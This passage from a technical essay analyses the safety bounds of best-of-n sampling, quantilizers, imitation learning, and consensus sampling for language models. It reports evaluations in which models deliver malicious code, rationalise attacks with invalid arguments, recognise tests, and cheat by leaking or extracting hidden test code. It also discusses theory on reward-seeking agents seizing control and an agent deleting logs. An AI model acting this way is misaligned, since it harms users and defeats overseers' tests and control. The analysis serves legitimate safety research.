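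With p = 29.2%, the bound for best-of-3 is 88%, and from n = 4 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. For n = 4, the exact worst case is 75%, the chance that at least one of the four runs is harmful. The honest attempts in these scenarios had already failed, so a scorer that checks only whether the challenge was solved would select a successful attack, and its rate of harmful selections could come close to 75%. The runs also act before they are scored, so four runs contain 1.17 attempted attacks on average, whichever one is selected.

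Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on p. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. With the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" added to the prompt, it attacked in 4 of 49. The bound becomes useless at n = 2 without that sentence and at n = 13 with it. The operator's replies also mattered. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The test software always replied that it should proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The same model might have attacked much less often if a human operator had refused.

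Astra's rate was about half of Sol's on OpenAI's coding tasks but more than four times Sol's in AISI's scenarios. The results are compatible because OpenAI's rates are averages over ordinary work, while AISI's are averages over situations chosen to provoke an attack. A developer choosing among Astra's attempts at tasks where honest approaches keep failing is closer to AISI's scenarios, and developers are most tempted to use best-of-n with a large n on those tasks.

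Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, so the bound is useless from n = 2. The rate was 32% for Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. Even at a rate of 0.3%, the bound allows best-of-100 to choose a harmful sample up to 30% of the time.

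The low figures for the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because, in their written reasoning, these models considered that the task might be a test of alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is safer behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. In the bound, p can differ between a prompt that a model recognizes as a test and the prompt it will get in use. Astra's rate may instead be too high, since it stated in 89% of runs that the command results were fabricated and may have been readier to attack for that reason. Some rates could also rise as attacks get easier. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account.

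### Training after imitation

People usually expect p to be small because the base distribution imitates humans, who rarely do disastrous things. This is somewhat plausible for a model trained only to predict human text, setting aside how closely the model matches the people who wrote it. Developers can also lower p during pretraining by removing text from which the model would learn to produce a particular harm. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this kind of filtering was an effective and selective safeguard in open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify, but that it would not necessarily hold up under fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. So even if p is low after pretraining, it may rise with later training.

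Developers almost always train their models further. Most models they now sample from have gone through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI states that its alignment work on Astra ran from the composition of pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. Such training can lower p for the harms developers target. For example, OpenAI claims in its safety overview that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or deleting data, in realistic browsing and office tests.

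For harms that the training scorer misses, reinforcement learning can raise p instead. It is itself a form of selection, but its effect isn't capped by a number of draws, as it is in best-of-n. Suppose a model trained only to imitate people takes a forbidden shortcut on 1 in 10,000 attempts at a hard task, and the shortcut earns full marks. If reinforcement learning then doubles the odds of the shortcut ten times, the rate rises to about 9%. The upper limit on how often best-of-10 does harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 93%.

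Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favours finishing the task caused Mythos 5's behaviour. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The clearly invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call their evidence about the cause relatively indirect, because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

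The proof holds however the model that supplies the samples was trained. But after reinforcement learning, we can't infer that p is small from the model's earlier training to imitate human text, so we have to measure p.

### Certifying a low harm rate

Suppose a tester draws m independent samples for one prompt, checks them all and finds no harm. Each sample is clean with probability 1 − p, so all m are clean with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

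p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The 3 in 3/m is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. If p were above 3/m, a test of m samples would include at least one harmful sample more than 95% of the time, so m clean samples support the claim that p is below 3/m with 95% confidence. Certifying that p is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean samples for a single prompt.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also works when some samples are harmful. A single harmful sample among the 300,000 raises the upper limit to about 1 in 63,000. If the tester also wants a lower limit, the interval splits the 5% between the two ends, and the upper limit for a clean result rises from 3/m to 3.7/m. The limits also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often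 the model picks less likely tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a model given the same prompt produced no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A certificate for one prompt at one temperature therefore does not cover the same prompt at another.

Published tests seldom come near these sample sizes for any one prompt. Five clean runs of one of AISI's scenarios would show only that p is below 45% for that scenario. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research by four frontier models. With m runs in total, a result like this limits the average rate over the scenarios to 3/m, but does not limit the rate for each scenario separately. OpenAI similarly says in its system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

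A certified limit of 3/m on p means that best-of-n does harm at most 3n/m of the time. The tester could also check best-of-n directly by running it many times and inspecting only the winners. Drawing m samples in total gives m/n winners, and if all are clean, the limit is again 3n/m. For best-of-100 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, both methods take 300,000 draws. The direct method needs 3,000 checks instead of 300,000, but its result covers one scorer and one value of n. The certified limit on p remains valid if the developer later changes the test suite or draws more samples.

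Both methods need an *oracle*, a way to identify harmful samples. Nazeri and colleagues allow a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. If the oracle misses half of the harmful samples, the limit on p doubles to 6/m, and if it misses all of them, finding no harm is no evidence that p is low. Taylor's bound covers even unforeseen harms, but a tester can certify p only for harms that the oracle can detect. Anyone with a cheap and reliable oracle could discard harmful candidates before choosing one, so certifying p is most useful when checking is slow or expensive, such as when each check takes an expert an hour, or when the same prompt will run many times. But 300,000 checks are also hardest to carry out in these cases.

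### Rates too small to sample

Several recent methods get information about rare outputs from far fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling*. They create unsafe versions of the model, which produce harmful outputs much more often, and sample from these. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. The average of these weights over all samples, counting harmless samples as zero, estimates p.

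Suppose the unsafe version is harmful half the time and each of its harmful outputs is 5,000 times more likely than under the original model. Among 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so averaging over all 500 gives an estimated harm rate of 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000.

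The method assumes that the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harm as the original. Suppose 9 in 10 of the original model's harmful programs contain a subtle security hole, and the unsafe version, tuned to write blatant malware, almost never writes that kind. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version will probably include none, and the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate, with no sign that anything is wrong. A tester could draw half of the samples from the original model to catch such cases. But for any harm that the unsafe version never writes, the limit is then 3 divided by the number of samples from the original model. The method therefore reduces the number of samples needed only for the kinds of harm that the tester knew how to make the model produce.

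Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates of this kind come without a guarantee, and they propose a method that gives a provable *lower* bound on p. Anyone with access to a language model's token probabilities can compute the exact probability of an output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of any set of different harmful outputs add up to at most p. To find likely harmful outputs, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless answers and push generation toward the harmful side. If the search works badly, the bound is weak but still valid, as long as the oracle is right.

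The method also assumes that once the beginning of an answer is harmful, no continuation can make it harmless. This makes sense for a threat or an insult, but less so for programs, since code that reads unchecked input on line 10 may check it on line 40.

A lower bound on p can show that best-of-n is unsafe but not that it is safe. If the search finds harmful outputs with a total probability of 1 in 200, the best-of-n limit is useless from n = 200 onward, and a hostile scorer would get a harmful output from best-of-200 at least 63% of the time. But if the total is only 1 in a billion, p may still be 1 in 200, because the search may have missed other harmful outputs.

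Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study the number of samples T it takes to get the first unsafe one, which they call the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*. They do this instead of estimating p, the probability that a single sample is unsafe. Best-of-n can return a harmful output only if at least one of its n draws is harmful, that is, only if T is at most n. If samples are independent and p is 1 in a million, there is a 10% chance that the first unsafe sample comes within about 105,000 draws.

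For each new prompt, the method predicts a number L such that T is at least L for, say, 90% of prompts.

1. Collect prompts like those the model will receive, and split them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, train a second model to predict T from the prompt. The guarantee does not depend on how good this model is.
3. For each calibration prompt, decide in advance how many samples to draw, within a total budget. Draw until the first unsafe sample or until that number runs out.
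4. Check how often the first unsafe sample arrived earlier than predicted, using only the prompts with enough draws to tell. Give more weight to prompts that had a small chance of getting that many draws, so that they stand in for similar prompts that got fewer.
5. Make the predictions more cautious until they are too high for at most 10% of prompts.

Once the predictor is trained, a new prompt needs one query to it and no samples from the language model. Davidov and colleagues tested the method on *RealToxicityPrompts* with Meta's Llama 3.2 and found its bounds more informative than those of the baselines. The guarantee doesn't require successive samples to be independent, so it can also cover revisions or an attacker's repeated attempts, if calibration uses the same procedure. It assumes that the prompts in use resemble the calibration prompts and that nobody changes a prompt's number of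 draws after seeing its responses.

The method can't certify a large L without drawing at least L samples for some prompts. If every prompt has at least a 1 in 10 chance of getting enough samples to test an L of 10,000, the average budget is at least 1,000 samples per calibration prompt. The theorem guarantees only 90% minus an allowance, which shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration prompts. Even in the best case, keeping the allowance to one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 210,000 prompts, though results in practice may be closer to 90% than the theorem guarantees.

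The method's guarantee is an average over prompts. A developer who keeps n below L for every prompt can expect a harmful candidate in at most about 10% of batches, but those batches may come from the prompts on which the model is harmful every time. If an average is enough, running best-of-n once on each of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and checking the winners can take less work. If no winner is harmful, the average harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Unlike this test, Davidov and colleagues' method gives each prompt its own L, so a developer can identify risky prompts before drawing any samples and use a smaller n for them.

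## Whether a model of safe authors is as safe as they are

Testing can put an upper bound on the harm rate p only for harms that someone can recognize, and only after a great many samples. It would be easier to infer that p is low from the behaviour of the people whose writing the model learned to predict. If the trusted distribution τ describes careful programmers who never plant malicious code, and β closely matches τ, then samples from β should almost never contain any. But training brings β close to τ in a sense that only weakly limits the probability of rare events.

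### What a low loss allows

A model learns to predict human text by reducing its *loss*, the average of −ln β(a) over texts a that people wrote. The loss is the sum of a fixed part, which depends on how unpredictable the writers are, and the KL divergence of τ from β, written KL(τ||β), which is the only part training can reduce. A KL divergence is an average over the first distribution in this notation, so KL(τ||β) is an average over what people write, while the KL divergence of best-of-n was an average over what the selection rule outputs.

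Suppose the people never cause a certain harm and β causes it with probability p. Everything the people write is then harmless, and β gives harmless outputs a total probability of 1 − p. Grouping the outputs into harmful and harmless, as before, gives KL(τ||β) ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)), or

p ≤ 1 − e^(−KL(τ||β)).

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per output therefore allows a harm rate of up to 1%. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token output has a total divergence of 10 nats, which raises the limit to 99.995%. Guaranteeing a harm rate below 1 in 100,000 for programs of that length would require a divergence of about a hundred-millionth of a nat per token. Developers could not confirm such a figure, because they see only the total loss, and nobody knows exactly how much of it comes from the unpredictability of human writers.

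These limits are worst cases. To reach them, β would have to match the people perfectly on harmless text, apart from scaling down its probability, so that its entire divergence came from the harm. Nearly all of a real model's divergence presumably comes from harmless differences, such as which synonym to use, so a model with a divergence of 10 nats could still have a p of 1 in a billion. But a low loss can't establish that p is so small. If a model plants malicious code in 1% of its programs, its loss rises by only 0.01 nats per program, which is too little to tell apart from the harmless differences.

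The quantilizer bound would need a limit on how much likelier the model β makes any output than the trusted people's distribution τ does. If that limit were M, best-of-n would do at most n × M times the harm the people do, because it makes no output more than n times likelier than β does. Training doesn't guarantee such a limit, and no finite M exists if β ever produces an output that the people never would.

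### Optimizing against an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study a developer who trains an agent to earn reward while limiting its KL divergence from a model, β, that imitates trusted people. They point out that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose the people (τ) never take some action, β takes it 0.5% of the time but otherwise matches them, and the agent copies β exactly. Then KL(τ||β) is 0.005 nats and the agent's divergence from β is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

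Their main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. The theorem's imitator uses *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized prediction method that considers every computer program that might be generating the people's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs start with more weight. Each weight then rises or falls according to how well the program has predicted the actions so far, and the imitator predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

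The theorem states that, after any event E that has not happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest achievable reward from then on, and its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits. Δ is the length of a short piece of extra code, which includes the bits needed to describe E, the reward, and how close to the highest reward the policy must come, plus a constant for the search procedure. Δ does not depend on how well the trusted people behave or on how long the agent acts. The result is worrying when the reward is flawed, because the surest way to earn nearly all of it may be to seize control of the reward signal. The proof has five steps.

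1. Take any program the imitator considers. Write a modified version that behaves identically until E happens, and from then on searches for a near-optimal policy and follows it.
2. The modification adds at most Δ bits, so the modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, both versions make the same predictions, so the data cannot change their relative weights.
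4. Every program has such a modified version, so the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. When E happens, all the modified versions predict the near-optimal policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it.

The logarithm of that ratio is at most Δ bits for the whole future. An agent can therefore imitate people until E happens, keeping its KL budget unspent, and then pay once to switch. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2 where the proof multiplies, which leaves it true but looser.)

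More training data barely helps. The number of demonstrations does not appear in Δ, and extra data matters only because E must be an event that has not happened yet. But simple new events remain available. Reaching time step T is a new event for every T, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions, such as a 1 followed by a billion zeros. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

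Limiting a different measure of distance can be worse than limiting KL. Under a limit on *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities two policies give to the same event, they prove that an agent raises the probability only of actions that maximize reward. This holds even if the imitation is perfect, and even for actions that the people never take. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

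### The silent teacher

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

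Mixtral was also the base model that the agent had to stay close to. The researchers could not find a workable size for the usual per-token KL penalty. A small penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a large one kept it from learning anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

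The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agents used most of their budget in the first few turns, and after that staying silent used almost none of it because Mixtral itself predicted more silence. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat agents' budget was enough for only part of this, and they fell silent less reliably. When the researchers doubled the conversation length without raising the budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agents more often. GPT-3.5-turbo, asked to compare transcripts, judged plain Mixtral better than the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

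An agent that always does something the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations diverges from it by ten nats. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people behave this way, and the agents exploited the error. This is the researchers' judgement, as they did not count real conversations. They also acknowledge a gap between the experiment and the theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being a good way to earn reward.

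### What best-of-n can reach

Cohen and colleagues do not analyse best-of-n, so extending the problem to it is an inference from their proof. The near-optimal bad policy has a share of at least 2^(−Δ) in the imitator, so an agent with a KL budget of Δ bits can follow that policy every time. Best-of-n can output it only if one of the n draws already follows it, which takes about n = 2^Δ samples of whole trajectories. Drawing 100 samples is therefore enough only when Δ is about 6.6 bits or less.

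The extra code has to include a planning procedure, which surely takes more than 6.6 bits. Even if Δ were only 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, the guaranteed share would be about 1 in 10^30, and best-of-100 would raise that to at most 1 in 10^28. The silent teacher is a more realistic case. If Mixtral produces such a conversation once in 22,000 samples, best-of-100 would select one at most once in 220. A strategy that takes the full 20 nats would appear in 1 sample in 485 million.

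However, 2^(−Δ) is a lower limit on the share of bad behaviour in the imitator, and the real share could be much larger. An open-minded imitator can't rule out actions in situations its data does not cover. Suppose an agent finds evidence of its own mistake in a log file, and no training text describes anything similar. If hypotheses with 1% of the weight predict that a person would delete the log, the imitator deletes it 1% of the time, even if no trusted person ever would. Best-of-10 with a scorer that rewards a clean log raises that rate to as much as 9.6%. So best-of-n can't seek out extremely unlikely strategies as an optimizer does, but it can multiply the chance of bad actions that come from the imitator's uncertainty about unfamiliar prompts. Measured harm rates also tend to be highest on such prompts.

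### Unlikely authors

A language model is trained on text by all kinds of writers, not one trusted person, and the prompt only narrows down which of them it continues as. In 2022 Adam Jermyn argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that drawing more samples reaches less and less likely writers. A model asked for a biologist's plan might write as a capable biologist who could be alive today. The best of many samples might read like that biologist on his best day, or like one more capable than anyone who is likely to exist. It might also come from a simulated deceptive AI posing as a good and brilliant biologist. Jermyn thinks the unusually capable humans are dangerous too, since one of them might invent a beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics easier.

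The bound covers this danger as long as p includes these authors. Suppose 1 sample in 10,000 comes from a simulated deceptive AI and half of these solve a hard problem, while ordinary samples solve it 1 time in 100,000. A developer who samples until one solves the problem needs about 17,000 draws on average and gets the deceptive AI's solution 83% of the time. If the developer instead takes the best of 20 samples, the chance that any of them comes from the deceptive AI is at most 0.2%, but 99.9% of batches contain no solution. When trusted people almost never produce what the developer asks for, a success is more likely to come from an untrusted source.

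Jermyn notes that a developer can also prompt the model to be "a good and extremely capable person". Such a prompt changes β, which raises the odds of bad outcomes without any extra draws. The factor n does not account for this increase.

One reader replied to the post that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a generative model, provided the training distribution really is safe and the task needs little filtering, but are not meant to be safer than the model they sample from. The same reader thought the possibility of an unsafe training distribution mattered more than the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering. Another objected that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn agreed that useful limits are unlikely. Taylor's proof, however, needs a limit only on the average harm under β.

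A third reader suggested prompting only for a pretty good biologist and training the model on its own outputs, so that its outputs for that prompt gradually improve. Jermyn thought a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch from imitating humans to imitating an AI, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from a median human to a very dangerous model. The selection also compounds from round to round, as in reinforcement learning.

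### The case for trusting imitation

Cohen, who led the silent-teacher experiment, has also defended imitation. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that no human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a model that did would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell apart from a person. The paper concludes that an advanced imitator is very unlikely to do this, because it will probably imitate people well.

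This is a strong argument that a good imitator would not do such a thing routinely. It is weaker for rare behaviour, such as one inhuman output in a million, which neither a judge nor the training loss would be likely to reveal. It also applies only to models that have had no reinforcement learning.

Still, nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe actions, and a purely predictive model is probably the closest approximation anyone can sample from. Its errors come from limited data and capacity, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be biased toward harm, unlike the errors that reinforcement learning can introduce. For best-of-n with a modest n, a predictive model that has never been through reinforcement learning may therefore be the best available base, even though we can prove little about p from its loss.

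Staying close to what people do also makes a model less useful. In a LessWrong thread with the same title as the 2024 paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that reward generalizes further than behaviour, since one might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if no person would take its intermediate steps. A third, who thought imitation might extend to new situations about as well as reward does, added that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe.

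### An imitator that asks for help

If β never gave any action a higher probability than τ does, the maximum ratio M would be 1 and best-of-n would do at most n times the harm of the trusted people. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator with almost this property. It keeps a list of models of the human, weighted by how well they have predicted the human so far. It ranks them by weight and uses every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to choose.

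The table shows a made-up example with three models of equal weight.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the models | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the email | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Forward the email | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Delete the archive | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ask the human | | | | | 0.20 |

If Model 1 is correct, the human never deletes the archive. An ordinary imitator that averages the models deletes it 2% of the time, but the pessimistic imitator never does, because one of the models it uses gives deletion zero probability. The guarantee requires the true model to stay among the models the pessimistic imitator uses. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays among them forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

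In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues use this imitator as the base for reinforcement learning. They prove that an agent within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the trusted people. The same inequality applies to best-of-n. Any output that the imitator completes without asking for help is at most as likely as it would be from the human, so selecting among n such outputs multiplies the human harm rate by at most n. If the human harm rate is zero, the rate after selection is also zero.

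Cohen and colleagues tried the 2021 design on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and α was 10^(−14), so if the models started with equal weights, the chance of ever dropping the true one was at most 5 in a billion. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator deferred to the agent about 487 times on average. Clients wanted a recommendation on roughly three-eighths of the steps, so the agent handled only about 4% of the requests. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

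The theory guarantees much less than this. The researchers prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so questions become rarer over time, but their upper bound on that sum is proportional to 1/α³. For the restaurant problem, the bound is about 2 × 10^50, which would allow a question at every step. The bound on harms that the human occasionally causes also weakens as α shrinks and the number of steps grows.

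The design also assumes that the list contains an exactly correct model of the human, which the researchers concede is infeasible in many contexts. The version that considers all programs is intractable, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues still had no practical way to approximate it. They thought an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but hesitated to recommend one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Long text would be a problem even with a perfect implementation. If the models disagreed enough to trigger a question at 1% of tokens, only one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-token text would finish without a question.

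### Agreement among several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that works with existing models. It takes k models, of which at least s are safe, without needing to know which ones. In each round it picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability of that output under each of the k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

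Suppose two of three models are safe and give a malicious program a probability of zero, while the third gives it 0.9. The average of the two smallest probabilities is zero, so the method never returns that program. If a harmless program has probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0, the two smallest average 0.2 and all three average 0.3, so the method accepts it with probability 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds.

The proof resembles the one for best-of-n. In each round, the chance of returning an output is the average of its s smallest probabilities, which is at most its average probability under the safe models. Over R rounds, the harm rate is therefore at most R times the safe models' average harm rate. Kalai and colleagues also show that consensus sampling is equivalent to drawing R samples from the safe models alone and letting the unsafe ones influence only which sample is returned, or whether any is.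 This is best-of-R with a scorer that may be adversarial. Picking the best of n consensus samples would multiply the safe models' average harm rate by at most n × R.

They tested the method with the image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third invisibly hid a fake credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image one time in three. Consensus sampling returned none for any of 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The two safe sources also agreed completely because they were the same model.

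The guarantee compares the output with the safest s models, so consensus sampling doesn't remove an error that most of the models share. Models trained on similar text may all give a small probability to the same harmful action in an unfamiliar situation. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while some jailbreak prompts get past the safeguards of many models at once.

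Different models must also overlap, meaning they often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Suppose two safe models agree on 99% of the probability at each token, and each puts the remaining 1% on tokens the other never uses. Over 1,000 tokens, their overlap is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With a hostile third model, consensus sampling would need about 46,000 rounds for a 63% chance of answering, and it would then allow 46,000 times the safe models' harm rate. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge overlap may be tiny for long text and think the method is more promising for yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. They also suggest having large models give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to hide anything harmful, which would limit the answers to what the small model can write.

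*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains, because it returns one of the rejected candidates if all R rounds fail. The paper's bound treats the chance of reaching this fallback as negligible, which is true only if the models overlap enough. In the example of 1,000 tokens, all 100 rounds would fail 99.8% of the time, so nearly every output would come from the fallback, and the proof does not limit the harm from those outputs. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can avoid this problem. In that example, any such method must make some output at least 46,000 times as likely as its average probability under some pair of the three models, and that pair could be the safe one.

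## How many samples to draw

The upper bound on harm grows in proportion to n, but the benefit of extra samples grows much more slowly. A developer therefore needs to know how large n must be for the task and how large it can be given the harm rate p.

### What a larger n gains

Some scorers give graded scores, such as a reward model that rates essays. If the scores of base samples follow a normal distribution, the best of n samples lies this far above the average sample:

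| n | Average score of the best sample, in standard deviations | Gain over the row above | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | p |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 10p |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 100p |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1,000p |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 10,000p |

Gains in true quality are smaller than these gains in score. If true quality is also normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, it rises by half as many standard deviations, which is 1.25 at n = 100.

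Measuring harm in units of score lets us compare it with the gain from drawing more samples. If p is 1 in 100,000 and one harmful output counts as a loss of 10,000 standard deviations of score, each draw adds up to 0.1 standard deviations of expected loss. The guaranteed net gain from best-of-n is then 0.67 standard deviations at n = 6, 0.54 at n = 10 and −7.5 at n = 100. If a harmful output counts for a tenth as much, the best n is about 40. Nobody can say precisely how much a serious harm should count, but with graded scores the guaranteed net gain is highest at a small n unless harm is very rare or mild.

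The gain can be much larger when a reliable check says whether an output is correct, as a proof checker does for formal proofs and a good test suite does for programs. If a fraction s of base samples passes, the chance that at least one of n samples passes is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If a fraction s of samples succeed, the chance that at least one of n samples succeeds is about 63% when n is 1/s and 95% when n is 3/s, so n must be near 1/s or a few times larger to make success likely. In the running example, 1 program in 100,000 has a security hole that the tests do not check for. If 1% of programs pass all the tests, best-of-100 finds a passing program 63% of the time and outputs a program with a hole at most 1 time in 1,000.

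A pass/fail check also limits the chance of using a program with a hole, and this limit does not depend on n. In the worst case, every program with a hole passes, and such programs make up p/s of the passing programs, or 1 in 1,000. If the developer picks at random among the passing programs and discards the batch when none pass, the chance of using a program with a hole is at most p/s times the chance that at least one program passes.

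| n | Chance that a program passes | General limit, n × p | Limit with a pass/fail check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.01% | 0.0096% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.1% | 0.063% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 0.3% | 0.095% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | 0.1% |

With 1,000 draws, the general limit is ten times higher than necessary. The tighter limit no longer holds if the developer then ranks the passing programs by something else, such as speed, since the fastest program may be fast because of the hole.

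Hard tasks are dangerous even with a perfect test suite because few programs pass, which makes p/s large. If only 1 program in 100,000 passes, p/s is 1, and every program that passes may have a hole. Raising s tenfold with a better model or prompt cuts the ratio as much as making holes ten times rarer, as long as p does not rise too.

### How the scorer ranks harmful samples

The limit n × p describes the worst scorer, and three simple cases show how much the scorer matters.

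- If it always ranks harmful samples highest, the output is harmful whenever any sample is, with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.
- If it is indifferent to harm, the output is harmful with probability p, whatever n is.
- If it always ranks harmful samples lowest, the output is harmful only when all n samples are, with probability p^n.

With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 100, these come to 9.5%, 0.1% and 1 in 10^300.

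Real scorers fall somewhere between these cases. Let the scores of harmless samples be normal, and let harmful samples have the same spread but a different average. When harmful samples are very rare, best-of-n changes the harm rate by these factors:

| Average score of harmful samples | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher | 3.4 | 8.2 | 17 |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
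| One standard deviation lower | 0.15 | 0.054 | 0.025 |

Even when the scorer moderately favours harmful outputs, the increase in harm stays far below the limit at large n. With that preference, raising n from 100 to 1,000 only doubles the harm. These factors assume a normal distribution, though, and nobody can check that assumption for harms that appear once in 100,000 samples. A few harmful outputs with extreme scores would bring the factor back towards n.

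Cheating is the clearest case of a harm that scorers favour. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of frontier AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In some intermediate submissions, for example, the model hid code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

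| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust, and it thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The gap still matters for best-of-n because a scorer that checks only whether the tests passed would count cheating attempts as successes.

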